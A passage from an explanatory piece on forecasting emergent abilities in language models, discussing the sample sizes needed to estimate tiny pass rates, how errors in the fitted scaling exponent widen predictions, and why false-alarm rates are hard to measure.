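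The forecaster would have to use the small models to estimate how the pass rate changes with model size, as well as the rate itself. Suppose a task's average pass rate is 0.01% in one model and 0.02% in a larger one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, the forecaster needs about 235,000 samples from each model. With several seeds at each size, the total runs into millions. This is feasible because the models are small, but on tasks with long answers or slow verifiers it may take more compute than the fine-tuning runs it would replace.

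Small errors in the estimated trend also matter more as the forecast extrapolates further. In the earlier example, a pass rate of 0.1% with α = 0.3 became 42% after a thousandfold increase in size. If the forecaster had estimated α as 0.25 or 0.35, the prediction would have been 29% or 54%. A forecast should therefore give a range, and the test should check how often the real result falls inside it.

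Measuring false alarms takes many tasks that never emerge. Even if the rule raised no false alarms, it would take 29 such tasks to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 10%. The four benchmarks that Snell and colleagues used all emerged, as did every task on which Wu and Lo tested their forecasts, so neither study could measure false alarms.
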